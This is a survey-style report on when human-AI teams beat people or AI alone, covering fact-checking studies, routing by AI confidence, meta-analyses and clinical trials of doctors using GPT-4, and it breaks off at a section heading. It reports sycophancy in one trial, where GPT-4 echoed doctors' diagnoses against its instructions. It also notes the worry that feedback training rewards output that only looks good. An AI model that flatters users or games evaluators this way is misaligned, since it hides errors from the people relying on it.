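# Human-AI teams on expert tasks: when AI help improves human judgement, and how to evaluate work that people cannot fully check

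## What does it mean for AI to lift an expert's performance?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that jointly produce one answer, decision or piece of work. For example, a radiologist may read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, or a lawyer may draft a memo with a chatbot. The hope is that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This has to be tested empirically, which is difficult because on hard tasks it is often unclear who was right.

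*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately people and an AI checker could fact-check the same 1,918 AI-written sentences. These were sentences such as this one about phosphorus and nitrogen, from Google's chatbot's explanation of why some lakes are green: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The people were paid online workers, not trained fact-checkers. The AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single worker and 80.6% for the majority vote of several workers.

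The workers were still useful where the checker was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the checker reported confidence of 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' answer on those sentences and the checker's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The gain is modest and may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used for scoring.

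An answer is "right" here if it agrees with the ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score accuracy. For the lake sentence and its companions, the ground truth was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers, so it was also human judgement, though from better-prepared people. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. When a well-calibrated checker reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Jain and colleagues ran their checker 50 times on each sentence and took as its confidence the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. This confidence was fairly well calibrated. Otherwise, it would not have helped to decide which 280 sentences to give the workers.

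### Person alone, AI alone, team

To measure what the AI or the person added, an experimenter needs three accuracy scores on the same task: the person alone (H), the AI alone (A), and the team (T). Augmentation means the team beats the unaided person (T > H). Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone (T > H and T > A).

Augmentation can easily occur without complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have scored 73% by accepting every prediction, so overruling the AI did more harm than good on balance.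 The same experimenters ran the same design on pictures of birds, with an AI of the same accuracy. This time the team achieved complementarity, scoring 90% compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, and that the hotel-review readers were not. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Usage varies between papers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also use "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one. In this report, that counts as good reliance.

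The right comparison depends on the alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the practical test is augmentation, meaning that the person does better with the AI than without it. Where the AI could do the job alone, augmentation is a weak result, because the hospital or law firm might do better still by removing the person. Claims that AI "lifts" experts often rest on evidence of augmentation but imply that the team also outperforms the AI alone.

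The slide is easy to make because experiments often don't report how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those effects, about one in eleven, included a score for the AI alone. On average, teams beat unaided people by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set with all three scores, teams scored about a third of a standard deviation below the better of the person and the AI working alone. The average result is therefore closer to the hotel reviews than to the birds. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that standard AI benchmarks compare the AI alone with the person alone and never test the team.

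Even when all three scores are known, complementarity is a narrow finding. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it for a particular task, dataset and way of working together, so it is not a general property of a model. T may change while A stays the same if different people do the task, or if they see the AI's answer at a different moment.

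### Doing the work and judging the work

A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion is doing a task with help. The worker who rated the lake sentence was instead judging whether work an AI had already done was any good. A person who does this is an evaluator (papers also say rater or judge). The three scores apply unchanged to evaluators, because judging is itself a task people can get right or wrong, and an evaluator can have an AI helper too.

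A doctor's mistake reaches a patient, but developers use evaluators' verdicts to train, test and monitor AI models, so a mistake that evaluators make consistently can spread into a model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues describe the standard worry that training on people's feedback rewards output that merely looks good when people cannot tell it from output that is good.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the effort to keep such judgements reliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The paper gives the example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much that is outdated, debunked or made up by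 strangers online. A person without medical training who wants sound advice has to get it from a source that contains more medical knowledge than they have and that they cannot trust.

The word "scalable" refers to the fact that AI systems take on harder tasks each year, but the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them, as the alignment researcher Jan Leike put it in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also lists the expense of frequent human evaluation, along with the complexity of what evaluators must assess, such as summaries of whole books and intricate computer code. Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest just covering more outputs. Under either name, the hope is to use AI to strengthen the evaluator. The evaluator and the AI helper then form a human-AI team, which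 can fail in the same ways as any other.

### Which tasks, and who can check them

A human-AI team is worthwhile only if both sides can make mistakes, those mistakes are serious enough to justify the extra labour, and the two sides make different ones. People most often take the last condition for granted. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a researcher and an AI may agree because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions, in which case the second opinion adds little. The fact-checking data meet this condition, though not by a wide margin. The 280 sentences where the AI checker was unsure were harder for both sides, but much less so for people. On those sentences, the checker's accuracy was 27 points below its overall figure, while the workers' majority vote was 9 points below theirs.

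These tasks vary enormously in how anyone could establish the right answer, and that matters as much as how hard they are.

At one end of the range, a computer can check the answer conclusively. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. No person could have read it all. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independently written checking programs had accepted it. Experts still had the small task of vetting the formal statement, to ensure that the theorem the computer had checked was the one mathematicians meant. People's understanding of the proof lagged behind its verification.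 Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed machine checks without an error, while a 265-page readable guide still rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

Most professional work is harder to check than this. A diagnosis has a right answer, but finding it may take a biopsy, months of follow-up or a panel of specialists. A long research report may contain hundreds of claims, and someone would have to trace each one to its source. These checks are possible but take so much work that researchers collect ground truth only in small quantities. Jain and colleagues had people check single sentences instead of whole chatbot answers, partly because good labels were easier to collect that way, but they still needed three trained raters for every sentence.

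Even expensive ground truth can be wrong. When it is based on expert consensus, a team can score badly for being right before the experts are. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Physicists in 1880 would have marked an AI wrong for denying that the aether existed.

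Some questions, above all questions of value, have no agreed answer to check against, so neither accuracy nor complementarity has an obvious meaning for them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get around this in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, writing that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection, which would be paradoxical if they were always accurate. The team conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and made a weaker claim, that people are the source of information about human values even when that information is hard to extract. The commenter accepted this but disagreed about what follows from it. The team wanted people to review an AI's proposals, with AI help to counter their biases, while the commenter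 thought that a sufficiently good predictor of the reviewers' verdict would make the review itself unnecessary. The weaker claim seems right, but it does not provide a set of correct answers for scoring a human-AI team.

Some questions fall between those that are hard to check and those that cannot be checked at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discussing *Can we safely automate alignment research*, uses "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods do much to evaluate. Such work may well have a right answer that nobody currently has a way to reach. However, people can sometimes judge an answer without an explicit test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say exactly how they know. They consider tasks dangerous when there are no clear criteria and human judgement is also systematically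 flawed, because evaluators will then approve wrong answers without suspecting a mistake.

### From Licklider to scalable oversight

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reports that when he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, and "define criteria and serve as evaluators". His proposal includes both of the positions described above.

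Licklider promised augmentation, a partnership that would think far more effectively than "man alone". He had little reason to ask that it also outperform the computer alone. The theorem-proving program he mentions worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and he expected the computer to play a clearly secondary part in diagnosis and pattern recognition. In the fact-checking case, by contrast, the machine is the stronger member overall. Licklider conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500 before then.

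Oversight research began from the evaluator's side of the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition shifted the emphasis from the scarcity of oversight to the supervisor's lack of skill. Between the two definitions, researchers proposed several ways to help the supervisor. One 2018 proposal was debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Other proposals that year would break hard evaluations into pieces simple enough for people to supervise, an approach that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups under iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

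For some years these were mostly proposals. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested testing them by having non-experts work with an AI and experts score the result afterwards. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Meanwhile, researchers in a separate field, human-computer interaction, had been measuring how people use machine advice, and the term "complementarity" took hold there. The two fields had little contact. Jain and colleagues argue that they are working on the same problem, since getting better judgements out of an evaluator with an AI helper is a question about how people and computers interact.

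## When can a person and an AI together beat either alone?

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 items, such as sentences to fact-check. The AI gets 880 right and the person gets 760. Both are wrong on 70. These numbers settle how the two sets of answers overlap:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 710 | 50 | 760 |
| Person wrong | 170 | 70 | 240 |
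| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

If a team sent each item to whichever member would get it right, it would fail only on the 70 items that both get wrong, and would score 93.0%. This is the highest score the pair can reach. The AI scores 88.0% alone, so the person can add at most 5 points. Those points come from the complementarity region, the 50 items that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. The person gets another 710 items right, but these don't raise the team's score above the AI's because the AI gets them right too.

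In symbols, with A for the AI's accuracy alone:

ceiling = 1 − P(both wrong)

ceiling − A = P(AI wrong and person right)

The ceiling depends heavily on how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the person would also get 24% of the AI's 120 errors wrong, or about 29 items, and the ceiling would rise to 97.1%. If the person got all 120 wrong, the ceiling would be 88.0% and the person could add nothing, despite still being right on 760 items. The person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy each stay the same in all these cases, so an experimenter can only tell the cases apart by comparing the answers item by item.

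### How much room real teams have

Campagner and colleagues published the counts needed for such a comparison from seven clinical datasets. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The ceilings below follow from those counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
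| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |

For all seven teams, the highest possible score was 9 to 16 points above that of the doctors or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only three teams beat both, and they were assessing spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions respectively.

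In every set, the doctors and the AI were wrong together more often than if their errors had been independent, though only barely for the X-rays. For inflammatory lesions, both were wrong on 10.3% of readings, compared with an expected 4.3% if their errors were independent. Researchers simulated the AI's advice in five of the seven sets, so the overlap in those sets partly reflects how they simulated it.

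In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) changed the overlap while holding the AI's accuracy fixed. They asked 144 online participants to classify 15 distorted photographs with advice from one of two AIs, each wrong on 4 of the 15. The researchers had trained one AI using people's answers as extra labels, to help it recognise the pictures people find hard. The complementarity region held 6.4% of the answers with the ordinary AI and 24.8% with the specially trained one. People working alone were wrong about 30% of the time in both groups, while the team's error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the specially trained one.

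This is good evidence that overlap matters, but not that developers should always train AI this way. On the full set of test pictures, the specially trained AI was wrong on 33.8%, compared with 26.7% for the other AI. The researchers made the two equally accurate by choosing which 15 pictures to use.

People and AI can also make different mistakes because they have different information. In Hemmer and colleagues' other experiment, participants estimated house prices with help from an AI that had each house's location, size and number of rooms, but no photograph. The AI alone was off by about $163,000 on average. Teams were off by about $160,000 when the person had no photograph either, and by about $148,000 when the person could see one. Only the second result was a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone.

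The ceiling limits teams that choose between two finished answers, but people who talk a problem through with an AI may reach an answer that neither had at the start. Hemmer and colleagues count this as a separate, "collaborative" potential. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant growth and an AI finds no growth at all. By comparing what each has noticed, the two may work out that the growth is benign.

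Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found signs that a person and an AI together can beat either alone. They analysed answers from 667 people to a pool of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone first, and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. Some of that gain may have come from people drawing out of the AI an answer it had failed to give when asked directly.

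Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply to it. Those teams achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better answer, whether the person's or the AI's. On every item the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

### Sending each item to whoever is likelier to be right

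In practice nobody knows in advance who is right on each item, so a team needs some clue. The simplest is the AI's own confidence. Let c(x) be the AI's stated confidence in its answer to item x, and choose a threshold t. The routing rule is then:

use the AI's answer if c(x) ≥ t, and the person's answer if c(x) < t

Above the threshold the team's answers are simply the AI's. Below it, the person's answers replace them. The team's accuracy T is therefore

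T = A + q × (H_low − A_low)

where q is the share of items below the threshold, and H_low and A_low are the person's and the AI's accuracy on those items.

In the 1,000-item example, the person could take the 150 items on which the AI is least confident. If the AI would get 90 of these right (60%) and the person would get 108 right (72%), the team's accuracy is T = 0.88 + 0.15 × (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.898, or 89.8%. The team has then made 18 of the 50 possible gains.

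The 18 is a net figure. The person might, for example, correct 40 of the AI's errors in this batch and get 22 items wrong that the AI had right. The other 10 items in the complementarity region would then lie above the threshold, where the AI is confident and wrong. This rule can recover them only by handing the person many items that the AI gets right.

The rule needs the AI's confidence to be calibrated because the threshold has to mark the point where the person becomes more likely to be right than the AI. If the AI is well calibrated, the person should take items on which its confidence is 65% whenever people get more than 65% of such items right. If the AI's confidence is 90% on items it gets right only 60% of the time, the rule leaves it with items that the person should have taken.

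The AI's confidence also has to be lower on the items it is more likely to get wrong, and calibration alone does not ensure this. An AI that reported 88% confidence on all 1,000 items could be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which 150 items to hand over. If those 150 were chosen at random, the AI would get about 132 of them right and the person about 114, so the team would score 86.2%, compared with 88% for the AI alone.

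The person's errors also have to fall on different items from the AI's. In the example, the AI's accuracy drops by 28 points on the low-confidence items, from 88% to 60%, while the person's drops by only 4, from 76% to 72%. If the person's accuracy had also dropped by 28 points, to 48%, they would have got only 72 of the 150 right, and the team would again have scored 86.2%, even though the AI's confidence was just as informative as before. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking team gained from routing because the workers' accuracy dropped less than the AI checker's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

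In most experiments the person, rather than a threshold, determines when to trust the AI, but the arithmetic is similar. In the example, the person and the AI disagree on 220 items, and the AI is right on 170 of them. A person who overruled the AI on a random selection of these items would be right only 23% of the time. To beat the AI, the person has to be right more than half the time when they overrule it.

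Campagner and colleagues proved a general version of this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the team always keeps an answer on which both agree. Then the team beats both members if and only if the person is right more than half the times they overrule the AI. In the bleeding study, doctors kept their own answer over the AI's 1,059 times and were right in 39% of those cases. In the colorectal study, where the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, they were right in 79% of such cases.

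### What theory can guarantee

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how different people's and AI systems' errors must be for the two together to beat either alone. They collected nearly 29,000 judgements from 145 people on 4,800 distorted pictures, and had five image-recognition systems label the same pictures. The people never saw the systems' answers. A statistical model combined the answers of two people, two systems, or one of each, using the confidence given with each answer.

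One definition of complementarity differs from the usual one by requiring a person and an AI together to beat both a pair of people and a pair of AI models. This comparison is useful for anyone who could hire a second expert or run a second model instead.

In their model, each member gives every possible label a noisy score, and a pair succeeds when the right label comes out on top after the scores are combined. The pair's accuracy depends on a single quantity, r, and rises with it. For two equally skilled members,

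r = d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where d is how strongly one member's scores favour the right label relative to the noise, and ρ is the correlation between the two members' scores. If ρ is 1, the second member repeats the first and r equals d, so the pair does no better than one member alone. Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines, and 0.4 between a person and a machine. With a correlation of 0.7, a second member raises r by about 8%. With 0.4, the rise is about 20%.

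A machine can sometimes help a person more than a second person would, even if the machine is less accurate than the person it helps. But Steyvers and colleagues found that human-machine pairs came out ahead only in a relatively narrow band, where the person and the machine were similarly accurate. The band would be wider if their scores were completely uncorrelated, but it would still have limits, because a much weaker partner adds too little to make up for its errors.

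Using confidence also improved accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their chosen labels, and 72.2% when it also used both members' confidence. The machines' confidence helped more than the people's, probably because each machine gave a score for each of the 16 possible labels, while people gave a single rating of low, medium or high.

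These results come from a model fitted to pictures with known answers, so it had learned how the members' judgements relate to one another and to the truth. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what is possible without that knowledge.

Peng and colleagues' theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. Two or more calibrated parties each state a probability that the answer is yes. A rule turns these probabilities into one answer, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule "reliable" if it does at least as well as the least accurate party on every set of items, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They proved that a rule can meet this requirement only by always following the same party, except that it may switch to another party who is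 completely certain, since a calibrated party that states 0% or 100% is always right.

A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of illness for the same 34 patients, 6 of whom are ill:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ill | 60% | 20% |
| 3 ill | 20% | 60% |
| 2 healthy | 60% | 0% |
| 2 healthy | 0% | 60% |
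| 12 healthy | 20% | 0% |
| 12 healthy | 0% | 20% |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill, and three of them are ill. The doctor gives fifteen others a 20% chance, and three of them are ill. The same holds for the AI. If each of them calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each misses three ill patients and wrongly flags two healthy ones, making five errors.

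If the clinic follows whichever of the two is more confident, it makes six errors, more than either the doctor or the AI alone. Each of the six ill patients gets an estimate of 20% from one and 60% from the other. The 20% estimate is more confident because it is further from 50%, so the clinic judges all six to be healthy. Averaging the two estimates gives 40% for each of these patients, so the clinic would miss all six that way too. Yet someone with records of similar past cases could diagnose every patient correctly, because only the ill patients get an estimate above zero from both the doctor and the AI.

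The AI's 20% is accurate over all the patients who receive it, but not over the three for whom the doctor says 60%, since all three are ill. Calibration describes each party separately, while a good decision rule depends on how the two judgements relate to each other. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) credits Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez with a stricter requirement, multicalibration, which considers the person's and the AI's confidence together. This requirement guarantees that at least one of the best decision rules is monotonic, meaning that higher confidence in "yes" never changes the answer to "no".

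The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone. It does not show that averaging, voting or following the more confident party usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two things that make successful methods work: independent errors, and data on how the parties' past judgements compared with the truth. A person's errors and an AI's may not be independent. For the routing rule above, using such data means choosing the threshold on items where the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer are all known.

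The exception for certainty also suggests a cautious way to divide the work: one party makes the decisions, and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. The theorem leaves some cases open, including questions with more than two possible answers. It also depends on how mistakes are scored. If the score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, averaging the probabilities ensures a score no worse than the worst party's.

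Two papers suggest that the conditions for a person and an AI together to beat either alone are hard to meet. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accounts for people misusing some of the AI's advice. In its model, an assisted person can beat both the unaided person and the AI only if the AI becomes strong enough to help before it becomes strong enough to match the assisted person on its own. The range of AI strength between these two points narrows as the person and the AI have more information in common. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models err in the opposite direction from people had little effect.

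### What happens in the average experiment

The theory suggests that results will be mixed, with gains where the person and the AI make different errors and the team can tell which of them to trust. The largest test of this is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team.

On average, the teams did better than people working alone but worse than the better of their two members. They beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of the better member by 0.23 (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

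The results varied greatly around that average. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the spread, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team. Two features of the experiments explained some of the remaining variation.

One factor was whether the person or the AI did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. People who are skilled at a task may be better at telling when to trust the AI, as was suggested for the hotel reviews and the birds. It may also matter that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, because people who mostly keep their own answers will score close to what they would have scored alone. If they are better than the AI, a few well-chosen changes are enough to put the team ahead of both. If they are much worse, the team has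 a large gap to close before it can match the AI.

The other feature was the type of task. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better member. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, gives spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. On creation tasks, where people produced open-ended content such as text or images, teams scored 0.19 above the better member. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and their 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so it is unclear whether these teams gained. The difference between the two types was statistically significant.

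Vaccaro and colleagues think teams do better on creation tasks because those tasks divide more naturally. A person can supply the idea for an illustration and leave the routine detail to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person then had to choose between the answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those experiments was 0.22, but with just four effects the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

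This meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. But the 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, which draws on almost entirely different studies, found a slightly larger shortfall. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that people with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone.

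The update offers more support for dividing the work. Relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they did not. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so their results may not apply to experts. Both patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

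The experiments may also underestimate what teams can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. They found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Such participants have little chance to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong, and Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that a team may need this knowledge.

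Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Teams in those conditions scored 0.12 above the better member, while teams without feedback scored 0.17 below. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Teams given explanations scored 0.30 above the better member when they also received feedback, and 0.31 below when they did not. This could help explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations. People may need to learn how often persuasive explanations accompany wrong answers before they can use explanations well.

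But the favourable figure rests on only 24 effects, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues present the link as a correlation that still needs direct experiments. They also point out that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback, which is a serious limitation for expert work, where the right answer may take months to emerge or may never emerge.

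## Does AI make doctors more accurate?

Researchers have run many randomized trials of doctors working with AI. In a typical trial, they randomly assign doctors to work with or without a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The doctors read vignettes (short written accounts of patients), and other doctors grade their answers without knowing who had help. Some trials also have the AI answer the same cases alone, which is necessary to test for complementarity.

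### Giving doctors a chatbot

An early trial found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors, about half of them still in training, an hour each to diagnose up to six patients from written case summaries. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

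Doctors' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so there was no clear sign that GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case. Its median score was 92%, and in the adjusted comparison it scored 16 points above the unassisted doctors. The interval for that difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points, partly because GPT-4 alone produced only 18 answers.

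Every doctor in the GPT-4 group whose chat log survived had used the model. Goh and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompts mattered. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote theirs on the spot. Nine of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before.

The scoring also rewarded thoroughness. Each case was worth 19 points, with only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing evidence for and against each, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis but wrote little would lose many points. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial was too small to tell whether this was a real gain.

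Goh's team found a clearer benefit when doctors had to decide how to treat a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through five vignettes that each revealed a patient's story in stages, and a randomly chosen half had access to GPT-4. Treatment questions often have no single right answer, so a panel of experts agreed on which answers should earn points. For a patient with a suspicious lump in the lung, for example, the best step may be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or a series of scans if the patient has a limited life expectancy.

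Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, which was not significantly different from the score of the doctors who used it. This time, simply giving doctors access to a chatbot was enough to bring them up to the AI's level.

Part of the gain came from longer answers. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes more on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. Graders also took nothing off for wrong suggestions, so doctors could gain by listing more of them. To check whether this scoring hid dangerous advice, the researchers had answers rated separately for potential harm. The two groups were similar. The likelihood of harm was rated high for 4.2% of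 answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those without it, and medium for 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively.

### Separate judgements, then a comparison

The weak result on diagnosis prompted a trial of a more structured way of working. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six vignettes and scoring as the 2024 trial, with 70 different doctors. Detailed instructions, rather than retraining, made GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure in which the doctor and the AI each analyse the case and the AI then compares the two analyses.

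In one version the doctor goes first:

1. The doctor reads the case and writes down up to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The doctor may look things up but may not use AI.
2. The doctor pastes the case and these answers into the AI system.
3. The AI analyses the case, under instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. It lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps.
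4. The AI draws up a table of all the diagnoses. For each one, the table shows whether the doctor, the AI or both proposed it, and what evidence supports it or counts against it.
5. The doctor can question the AI about any of this, and then keeps or revises the original answers.

In the other version the AI goes first. The doctor sees its analysis before writing anything, and the comparison table is optional.

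Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. In both versions, doctors therefore did better with AI than without it (augmentation), but they did not outperform the AI alone, as complementarity requires.

No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI. The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore a before-and-after comparison of the same doctors, some of whom might have improved their answers just by taking a second look. The gap between 75% and 85% is better evidence because it is between two randomly assigned groups.

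This procedure could plausibly succeed where plain access had failed. A doctor with an ordinary chatbot must decide when to consult it and what to ask. One who already suspects a blood clot may ask only about blood clots, and never learn that the AI would have ranked a different disease first. Everett and colleagues' system made the AI analyse the whole case every time. Doctors who have already written down an answer are also less likely to overlook it when they read the AI's. The table then identifies the disagreements, where one side might correct the other, and gives the doctor evidence to check.

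The results best support the first of these explanations, that showing doctors a complete AI analysis helps. A third of the doctors who went first never asked the AI anything beyond the required step, yet all of them changed something after reading its output. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored at least as well, even though they had formed no judgement beforehand and could skip the table. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher than the doctors who went first.

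The judgements were also less independent than intended. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues concluded that the doctor's answers had influenced the AI despite its instructions. They link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. An AI that repeats the doctor's mistakes cannot correct them, so a safer version would withhold the doctor's answers until the AI had finished its own analysis.

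Everett and colleagues credit the gains to their design, since unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone scored about the same in their trial as in the 2024 one. That is plausible, but the doctors in the newer trial also used AI more often, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the older one. A third group with an ordinary chatbot would have separated the effect of the design from the effect of experience. Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. Among doctors who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases afterwards and fell in 12.

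### Comparing doctors with their own first answers

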